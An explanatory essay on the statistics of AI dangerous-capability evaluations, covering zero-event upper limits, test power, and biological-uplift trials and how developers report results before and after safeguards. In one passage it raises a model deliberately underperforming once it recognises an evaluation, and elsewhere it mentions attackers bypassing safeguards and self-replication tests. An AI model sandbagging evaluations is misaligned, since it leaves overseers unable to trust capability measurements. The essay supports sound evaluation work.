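The stricter the correction for multiple tests, the more often a suite produces no positive results. How much such an outcome shows depends on the power of the tests. In the suite of forty, the uncorrected 5% test gives a non-significant result 95% of the time when a capability is absent and 36% of the time when it is weak. A non-significant result is therefore about 2.6 times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is weak, which is mild evidence of absence. With the Bonferroni correction the ratio falls to 1.2, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence against a weak capability, though it is still good evidence against a strong one.

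Evaluators can report more than "not significant" by calculating which effects their data rule out. The calculation is simplest when the hazardous behaviour never appeared.

### The rule of three

In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave doctors a rule for judging treatments with no recorded complications. If none of n patients had a complication, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. To derive it, suppose that a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent trial. The chance that n trials all miss it is (1 − p)^n, and the limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

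(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded up from 2.996.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series included an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, because some series were small.

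If an AI model gives no harmful answer in 520 trials, the limit is 0.57%. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 trials is well below that limit, and 520 trials would miss it 59% of the time. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) express the rule differently in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, writing that after n patients without an event, three events among the next n would be quite possible.

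A suite of forty clean tests produces forty of these limits, each with up to a 5% chance of being too low. To keep the chance that any of them is too low to at most 5%, evaluators can use the Bonferroni correction, which replaces 0.05 with 0.05/40. With 520 trials per test, each limit then rises from 0.57% to 1.28%.

The limit is not an estimate of the risk. A model with 50 clean trials has a limit of about 6%, but it is not necessarily more dangerous than one with 520. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends a prior based on existing knowledge. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different limits. After 520 clean trials, the upper 95% limit is 0.57% with a uniform prior and about 0.37% with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice.

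Running too few trials can also produce what looks like a real change in behaviour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models' tools failed at random, at rates as low as 1 in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, the researchers ran at most 50 trials in each of 90 combinations of conditions, and no tool failed in any of these trials. In a summary graph, this would look the same as an effect that vanished when failures became rare. But even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures.

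Evaluators can also set an upper limit on the probability of behaviours that nobody listed in advance. *CITE* (2026), a method for deciding how many answers to sample from a language model, limits the probability of each kind of answer that has not yet appeared. At most 1/u kinds of answer can each have a probability of u or more, so the method allows for that many chances of an error. If evaluators used the full 5% error allowance for this limit, it would be about 1.4% after 520 independent answers to the same prompt. The limit holds only if each answer belongs to a single category, and it covers new hazards only if someone would recognise them on sight.

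### When an attacker can try repeatedly

These limits all apply to a single trial, but people who misuse a model can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.57%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 44%. One persistent user could therefore pose a substantial risk even if a suite found no positive results in 520 trials.

For a task with several steps, the risk also depends on the consequences of a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests that divide a long task into milestones and start the AI agent from a prepared state at each one. They took their example from a 2024 evaluation in which Mary Phuong and colleagues tested whether models could spread by themselves. On one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

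Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, using a 97.5% confidence level. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record covers 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record covers only 10. (An attempt here means one try at one milestone.)

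The difference arises because forty failures are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes in total, but one that must start again after a failure needs four in a row, which at that rate has a probability of only about 0.006% from any given start.

Both calculations assume that the agent's chance of success in real use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. This could easily be false. If 8.8% of users knew a trick that makes every step succeed, tests with randomly chosen users would find a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, but 8.8% of complete tasks would also succeed, instead of 0.006%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that they did not test this assumption in their audit. They also cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can understate how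 often agents complete the whole task.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

A model can pass an ordinary test because the test had too few trials to detect a dangerous capability. Evaluators can prevent this by starting from the null hypothesis that the capability is at or above the level of concern. They then reject that hypothesis only if the data would be unlikely at that level, so a test with too few trials is inconclusive.

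Bukkapatnam and Karuturi formalise this approach in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They ask when evaluators who observe k successes in n independent trials can conclude that the true success rate is below a safety threshold p₀. They applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

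For a clean result, evaluators can reject the reversed null hypothesis at the 5% level if (1 − p₀)^n is at most 0.05. A false rejection now means a missed danger, so the Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of missing a danger but makes harmless models harder to clear, the opposite of its effect before.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials for one capability | Clean trials for each of 40, with Bonferroni |
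|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 666 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,682 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 66,843 |

The same reversal works for measured effects. Suppose the level of concern in the suite of forty is an effect of 2, the size of a weak capability. At the 5% level, the evaluators clear a capability if its estimate is below 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. They wrongly clear 5% of weak capabilities, while the ordinary test misses 36%. But they clear only 64% of absent capabilities, or 15% with the Bonferroni correction.

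An estimate between 0.355 and 1.645 is too low for the ordinary test to report the capability and too high for the reversed test to clear it. The chance of an estimate in this range is 31% whether the capability is absent or weak. Evaluators should list these results as unresolved, because a report that lists only positive findings would not distinguish them from cleared capabilities.

### One claim about forty capabilities

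A developer may want to make the single claim that all forty capabilities are below their levels of concern. This claim needs no correction for multiple testing if every test passes, even though it rests on forty tests. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection–union test, and Roger Berger set out the argument for it in 1982.

Suppose a developer claims that a model's success rate is below 1% for each of forty capabilities, and makes this claim only if all forty tests pass. If the claim is false, at least one capability has a rate of 1% or more, and its test has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all forty pass is then also at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other. The developer therefore needs 299 trials without a success per capability, instead of the 666 needed if the 5% were divided equally among the forty tests.

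If one test fails, the developer cannot drop that capability and make the same claim about the other 39, because that would mean choosing the claim after seeing the results. Suppose 14 of the capabilities have a rate of exactly 1% and the tests are independent. The chance that all 14 pass is practically zero, but the chance that at least one passes is 51%. A list of individually cleared capabilities would then be more likely than not to contain an error, so it needs the correction.

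If the trials are independent across the whole suite, forty clean results support an even stronger claim. With 520 trials per capability, the chance of no positive results in the entire suite falls below 5% once the forty rates add up to about 0.58%. The evaluators can therefore put a 95% upper limit of about 0.58% on the sum of the rates, whereas adding the forty separate limits would give 23%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how the rule of three becomes more pessimistic than its stated 5% level when people combine several limits.

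Requiring every test to be clean can also fail harmless models. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a 22% chance of passing the 299-trial test when the true rate is 0.5%, half the level of concern. With forty such tests, a model with a rate of 0.01% for every capability, a hundredth of the level of concern, would pass them all only 30% of the time.

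The evaluators could avoid most of these failures by running 473 trials per capability and allowing one success in each test. Passing a test would still rule out a 1% rate with the same confidence, and the harmless model would pass all forty tests about 96% of the time. But the evaluators must choose the allowance before testing, because otherwise they could excuse whatever success they saw.

### Stopping a test early

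Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how likely the results are under two possible success rates and can be stopped as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

Suppose the evaluators compare a rate of 0.1% with a rate of 1% and allow about a 5% chance of error in each direction. Every clean trial multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Every success divides those odds by ten, and it takes about 254 more clean trials to restore them. The evaluators clear the capability when the odds reach 19 to 1 and conclude that the rate is too high when they fall to 1 to 19.

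If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test needs about 415 trials on average. That is about a third fewer than the 628 needed by a fixed test that has comparable error rates and allows two successes. But the sequential test can't clear a capability in fewer than 326 trials, even if none succeeds, while a fixed test that allows no successes needs only 299. The saving comes from needing fewer trials to allow for an occasional success, and it matters most for expensive tests such as AISI's simulated network.

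Their paper includes two corrections for testing several capabilities, Bonferroni and Simes. The Simes test compares the sorted p-values with the same rising limits as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Used alone with reversed null hypotheses, it can show only that at least one capability is below its level, a much weaker claim than a developer usually wants to make.

### How much power do existing suites have?

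Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what eight public suites could establish given their sizes. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company. For the main comparison, Kaur assumed that an older model produced harmful output on 1% of prompts and a newer one on 0.5%, then simulated 8,000 tests for each suite size. The table shows how often a one-sided test at the 5% level detected the improvement.

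| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reached 80% power, which would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts, the older model would produce about five harmful outputs and the newer one between two and three, so chance could easily hide the difference. When Kaur assumed a higher harm rate of 8%, half the suites had adequate power to detect a halving of that rate.

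A suite that is too small to compare two models can still be large enough to rule out a given rate for one of them. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. On 520 prompts, a clean result is nearly 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. With at most 100,000 trials, clean results cannot double the odds in favour of a halved rate if the original rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

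The audit is less informative about the individual suites than its table suggests. Kaur assumed the harm rates, so the calculations differ between suites only in the number of prompts. XSTest mainly measures whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Neither measures how often a model gives harmful help, as Kaur acknowledges.

#### Are the trials independent?

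The calculations also assume that trials are approximately independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. By the same correction, comparing two models with 80% power would take about 7,000 prompts per model instead of 3,679.

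Kaur describes this correction as a rough guide for clean results and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between groups. With the same groups and correlation, that model raises the upper limit after 520 clean prompts from 0.57% to about 0.82%. If the correlation were 0.5, the limit would be about 2%. A correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of missing a behaviour with a 0.1% rate from 59% to about 70%. Kaur's conclusion that small suites cannot rule out rare harms is therefore stronger if the independence assumption fails.

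Dependence between results can help, however, when evaluators compare two models. Kaur's power figures treat the two sets of results as unrelated, but evaluators can give both models the same prompts and compare the answers in pairs. In the best case, the newer model would fail only prompts that the older one also fails. About 1,350 prompts would then give 80% power, so 3,679 is not a minimum for every design.

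The result also depends on whether a trial is a prompt or a response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The harm rate per response would better describe what users receive, but it can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

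Testing more prompts of the same kind would not show how the model behaves on other kinds. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Without an argument that they do, a clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for the kind of prompts the evaluators used.

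### Imperfect elicitation

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked when a study reports no adverse events, and how many patients they followed for how long. Reporting the number of trials in an AI screening suite answers only the second question.

Suppose that a skilled attacker would succeed with probability p in each trial, but the evaluators' prompts and tools bring out only a fraction s of that success rate. They observe successes at the rate s × p, so a clean result gives

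s × p ≤ about 3/n, and therefore p ≤ about 3/(s × n).

If s is one half, the limit after 520 clean trials is 1.15% instead of 0.57%, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 598 clean trials instead of 299. In the software-exploit case that Barnett and Thiergart describe, the first test achieved 5% and a better scaffold achieved 71%, so s was about 5/71, or 0.07. With elicitation that poor, the limit after 520 clean trials would be about 8%. If s is zero, no number of clean trials gives a limit.

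The same problem affects every other method in this section. In the suite of forty, a weak capability elicited at half strength has an apparent effect of 1 instead of 2, so the reversed test would wrongly clear it 26% of the time instead of 5%. The intersection–union argument also fails, because it requires each test to have at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a capability. A sequential test would reach the wrong conclusion sooner, since every failed elicitation counts as another clean trial.

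Evaluators can measure part of the problem with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If their procedure succeeds on the reference model only half as often as it should, they can adjust the limit to account for that. Kaur also recommends estimating how often the procedure succeeds against a model with acceptable risk. In one illustrative case, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable rather than dangerous by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

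When an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Counting each prompt as a trial would greatly overstate the evidence. An independent repetition needs a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first campaign.

How good the elicitation must be depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators need to find only the capabilities that human attackers could elicit, and that evaluators may have an advantage over attackers if they can fine-tune the model or test a version without safety training. That advantage disappears if attackers obtain the model's weights. For an AI system acting on its own, evaluators would have to find every capability the system itself could use, and they have no principled way to tell whether they have done so. If the model under test deliberately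 underperforms when it recognises an evaluation, a positive control may not help, because the reference model may not do the same.

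## Have studies of AI help with biological threats understated weak effects?

Evaluators can question a model thousands of times, but they need human participants to measure how much it helps people. Trials measure this help as uplift, which is how much better people with the model perform a task than people without it. These trials are expensive, so most are small and have little statistical power, which correcting for multiple tests reduces further. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 led to a dispute over whether such a correction had hidden a real effect.

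### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and the experts among them used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing who had used the model. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

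With GPT-4, experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages, for every measure, task and group. After a Bonferroni correction, no difference was significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". In a footnote, it added that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. It did not specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

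OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it treated as concerning. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again no difference was statistically significant. Counting people above a cutoff makes a weak effect harder to detect, because a rise from 4 to 7 doesn't change the count. If scores follow a normal distribution, even a cutoff at the median discards about a third of the information, and a cutoff near the top discards more.

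In the same report, OpenAI wrote that many statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, but that false negatives may be much more harmful when evaluating a model's risks. It had designed the trial as a tripwire, which is unreliable if it misses effects. It also acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. OpenAI had kept the number low because a larger trial would have taught more people about creating biological threats. Since increasing the sample size to gain statistical power carries this risk, the choice of statistical test matters more.

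### Was the correction a mistake?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. In his view, the correction suits a search through many unrelated hypotheses, but this trial had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He wrote that OpenAI had, probably by accident, done the opposite of p-hacking, in which researchers try many tests until a weak result looks significant, and so had understated the risk. He asked for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test, one that the researchers commit to before collecting data.

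The more tests OpenAI corrected together, the larger a difference had to be for the study to detect it reliably, but OpenAI does not state how many it included. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. The table shows the smallest difference that a one-sided test could detect with 80% power, given 25 people in each arm (the people who receive the same treatment).

| Comparisons corrected together | Significance level for each | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
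|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | about 0.7 |
| Two (total accuracy for experts and for students) | 2.5% | about 0.8 |
| Ten (accuracy on each task, in each group) | 0.5% | about 1.0 |
| Fifty (every measure, task and group) | 0.1% | about 1.1 |

If GPT-4 raised scores on a task by half a standard deviation, a test with no correction for multiple comparisons would detect the effect 55% of the time. Correcting for 50 comparisons would reduce that to 9%.

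The test in the footnote is more sensitive partly because it has no correction and partly because total accuracy combines five tasks, which cancels out some of the chance variation in a person's scores. Suppose GPT-4 adds half a standard deviation on every task, and each person's scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3. The gain in total accuracy is then about 0.75 standard deviations, and an uncorrected test would detect it 85% of the time. With a correction for testing both experts and students, the test would still detect it about 76% of the time. OpenAI could therefore have kept a correction and most of the test's power by testing the totals instead of the separate tasks.

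Whether the result in the footnote counts as a finding depends on when OpenAI chose total accuracy as a measure. OpenAI named no main outcome in its report and mentioned no preregistration. If total accuracy was the main outcome before anyone saw the data, Marcus is right. The other measures would be irrelevant to this test, and OpenAI should have led with the finding that GPT-4 improved accuracy. However, with a main test for each group, the p-value would have to be below 2.5%, and the footnote doesn't include it.

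If OpenAI picked total accuracy after seeing the results, it had ten totals to choose from, five for each of the two groups. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The result would then be a good reason to run another trial, but weak evidence of uplift by itself. Accuracy is a natural main outcome for a study of access to dangerous information, which favours Marcus's reading, though a researcher could also have argued for completeness.

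Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks. He compares this to five coin flips, which would all favor GPT-4 with a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 arm happened to have more skilled experts, it would tend to lead on every task. If the differences on the five tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the probability would be 1 in 6. He also points to one task on which four of 25 experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 and only one of 25 did without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would still put at least four of those five experts in the GPT-4 arm 17% of the time.

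His objection to the reassuring interpretation is stronger, because a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. The footnote gives enough information to estimate roughly how large the effect could be. If it refers to the experts, their gain of 0.88 points was at least 1.68 standard errors above zero, so the standard error was at most about 0.52. At that upper limit, the data would be compatible with a true gain of up to about 1.8 points. "At most a mild uplift" therefore fairly describes the estimate, but the true effect could have been twice as large.

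### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, avoided the dispute over the main outcome by registering it in advance. They also tested practical work instead of written answers. Their 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

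The trial had five tasks, and its primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI models achieved this (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with the models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results were compatible with the models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

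Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per arm would have 90% power to detect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Given the actual success rate, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling. Because there were so few successes, they used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the usual comparison of two proportions and would have detected the doubling only about a quarter of the time.

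The researchers did not correct for testing several individual tasks, because each task measures a different skill and they considered a correction too conservative. But no task showed a significant difference between the groups when all participants were included. The closest was cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with the models and 62.5% without them (p = 0.025). That difference would be significant if tested alone, but not with a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125. Restricting the analysis to regular attenders also makes the randomized comparison less reliable, because the models may have influenced who kept attending.

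#### What pooling the tasks added

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model that partially pooled the effects across all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. For the three core tasks together, the risk ratio rose from 0.79 in the raw data to 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical task of this kind, including ones outside the trial, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

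Pooling made weak effects look smaller in the suite of forty because most of the other effects were zero. Here it instead picked up a possible weak effect that the main test had almost no chance of detecting. The primary outcome rested on only nine successes, so the pooled estimate depended heavily on the five individual tasks, and people with AI models had done better on four of them.

The higher estimate depends on the assumption that the AI models help with all five tasks to a similar degree. On the one task where people with the models did slightly worse, the models often gave wrong answers. If the AI models do hinder people on that task, pooling the tasks will partly hide this. The pooled statistical model scored only slightly better in cross-validation than one that treats the tasks separately (−309.0 against −310.8, where higher is better). Hong and colleagues disclose that they chose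 this analysis after the trial, and they report that other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates but different ones for individual tasks.

The interval for a typical task runs from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. Under the pooled model, there is an 85.5% probability that the AI models help at all and roughly a one in eight probability that they at least double the success rate. For the core sequence, applying the pooled interval to the internet-only success rate of 6.6% gives a rate between about 4.5% and 15.5% with the AI models. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it can't rule out a doubling.

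A finer measure of progress gave a clearer signal. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher among people with the models. In a separate analysis of how far people got, the probability that the models helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. The 21 results are not independent, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. But counting steps can distinguish people who nearly finished from people who never started, whereas the primary outcome counts both as failures.

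### Other trials of uplift

A small trial can detect a strong effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and computer-based problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI models. That is a ratio of about 3.4, while the headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is so far from 1 that the result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for thousands of tests.

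The assignment was less rigorous than in the laboratory trial, because ten participants alternated between working with and without the models. The contrast with the laboratory result is still striking, and the most obvious explanation is that models can more easily help people answer biology questions than do laboratory work. The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so Zhang and colleagues may have understated how much the models could help someone who knows how to use them well.

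Several earlier trials were too small to detect weak effects. Zhang and colleagues give 8 to 10 participants as an example of the size of earlier uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people who had OpenAI's o1 and the internet with people who had only the internet, and states that its pilot lacked the statistical power for significant results. Small trials can still influence safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

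#### Amazon's rule for material uplift

The largest of these trials, which also had one of the strictest rules, was reported by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested a pre-release model at Amazon with 527 participants who had limited scientific training. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and specialists scored it without knowing whether the participant had used the model. One group used the model from the start, another never had it, and a third wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan the next day. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one.

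The researchers count uplift as material if at least one measure shows, in both comparisons, a difference that is significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's scale. By this rule, they found material uplift only in the radiological area. They found none in biology, although specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of cases, above the 10% threshold set for that separate criterion.

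Gupta and colleagues require both tests so that a finding is more than statistical noise, but the rule can easily miss an effect of the size they consider important. Suppose the model's true effect on one measure is exactly 10% of the scale in both comparisons. Each estimate has about an even chance of falling below 10%, so the measure fails in at least half of all trials. If the errors in the two comparisons were independent, it would fail in three quarters of them. A larger trial would not help, because each estimate would still be as likely to be too low as too high. The rule is easier to satisfy overall than this example suggests, since a result on any one of many measures is enough.

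The requirement to pass both comparisons affected the result in chemistry. The researchers found that the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans, but the effect did not meet the full rule, so their summary table shows no material uplift. They describe the partial effect in the text. On a scale from 1 to 10, the same rule would require a gain of 0.9 points, and OpenAI's experts gained 0.88.

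After the radiological finding, Amazon trained the model to resist such requests and updated its content filters. In a new test with the same rule, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The safeguards may well have worked, but the model could have fallen short in a repeat test even without them. Estimates that pass a strict rule tend to be too high (the winner's curse), so those behind the original finding may have been inflated.

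Gupta and colleagues also summarise an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. Some teams had a language model as well as the internet, and the trial found no significant difference in quality between their plans and those of the other teams (p = 0.64). Even with the teams split as evenly as possible and no correction for multiple comparisons, a trial of that size has an 80% or better chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

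## Which evaluation results reach the published report?

OpenAI published the number of participants and the average gains in its 2024 trial of GPT-4, so readers can estimate how large an effect the trial might have missed. Developers publish less detail about many other tests. After running a suite of tests, a developer chooses which ones to name in the system card, which version of the model to describe, which score to give for each test and whether to combine the scores. Any of these choices can hide a weak capability that the tests detected.

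### Averages over many hazards

Suppose a developer publishes only the average score over 40 tests. If a new model scores 40% on a test where its predecessor scored 0%, and the other 39 scores stay the same, the average rises by one percentage point. If those 39 scores each fall by about one point instead, the average doesn't change.

Random variation can easily obscure a one-point change in the average. Suppose each test has 100 independent tasks, and both models solve about half the tasks on the other 39 tests. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a one-sided 5% test would detect the one-point rise only 23% of the time. The change is unmistakable in the results for the single test, where the new model solves 40 tasks and the old one solved none.

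Averaging scores makes sense for tests of much the same skill, but an average across different hazards can hide a single capability that may be enough to cause harm. Publishing only the highest score can exaggerate the danger. If a model lacked all forty capabilities in the suite, its highest estimate would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero, which looks like a weak capability. Readers need all forty scores and the number of trials behind each.

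The average score on a single test can also mislead. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who ran 14 frontier models through more than 500 benchmark runs, points out that an agent with a 70% success rate may fail the same tasks every time or fail unpredictably on different ones. An accuracy score also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures. The researchers want evaluators to publish the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. Their work concerns reliability in ordinary tasks, but the argument also applies to dangerous capabilities. On a 100-point scale, a model that produces a complete weapon protocol once in 100 attempts and nothing useful otherwise would average 1, while a harmless model that always gives a vague outline might average 10.

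Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases. But a maximum means little without the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5.

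### Before or after safeguards?

Developers often test one version of a model with its safeguards and another that rarely refuses. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions on a chemical weapons test but refuses 90% of them. It scores 8% with its safeguards, but an attacker who gets around them has a model that scores 80%. A reader who sees only the 8% can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or refused to answer.

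In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, which does AI safety research, argue that developers should publish evaluation results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could gain by tricking the model, retraining it or stealing its weights, and results with safeguards show whether the protection works. The researchers found that most developers had published only one of the two.

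| Model | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 | yes, from a "low-refusal" version | no |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | no | yes |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | no | basic ones only |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | no, only a general statement | no, only a general statement |
| DeepSeek R1 | no | no |

Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1. Without knowing the size of the test, nobody outside Meta can judge how large an uplift the test could have detected. Part of the survey was already out of date when FAR.AI posted it in July 2025. It describes OpenAI's report on o3 as still to come, but OpenAI had published that report in April.

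Bowen and colleagues also ran a small demonstration. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other models with fewer than 15%. o1 therefore looks as worrying as GPT-4o if only knowledge is considered, but much like the less knowledgeable Gemini 1.5 Pro if only compliance is. The demonstration illustrates the argument but does not establish how dangerous any of the models was, because a model can comply and still give a wrong answer, and Bowen and colleagues call their risk thresholds arbitrary.

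Removing the safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues note that in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological evaluations. They suggest that training a model not to refuse may damage its other abilities. A developer that published only the results from the version without safeguards could therefore understate the model's capability too.

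### Unpublished versions and dropped failures

The format of a test can determine whether a real improvement shows up in the scores. OpenAI's report on o3 included a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, the easier version may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio published the recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not disregarded it.

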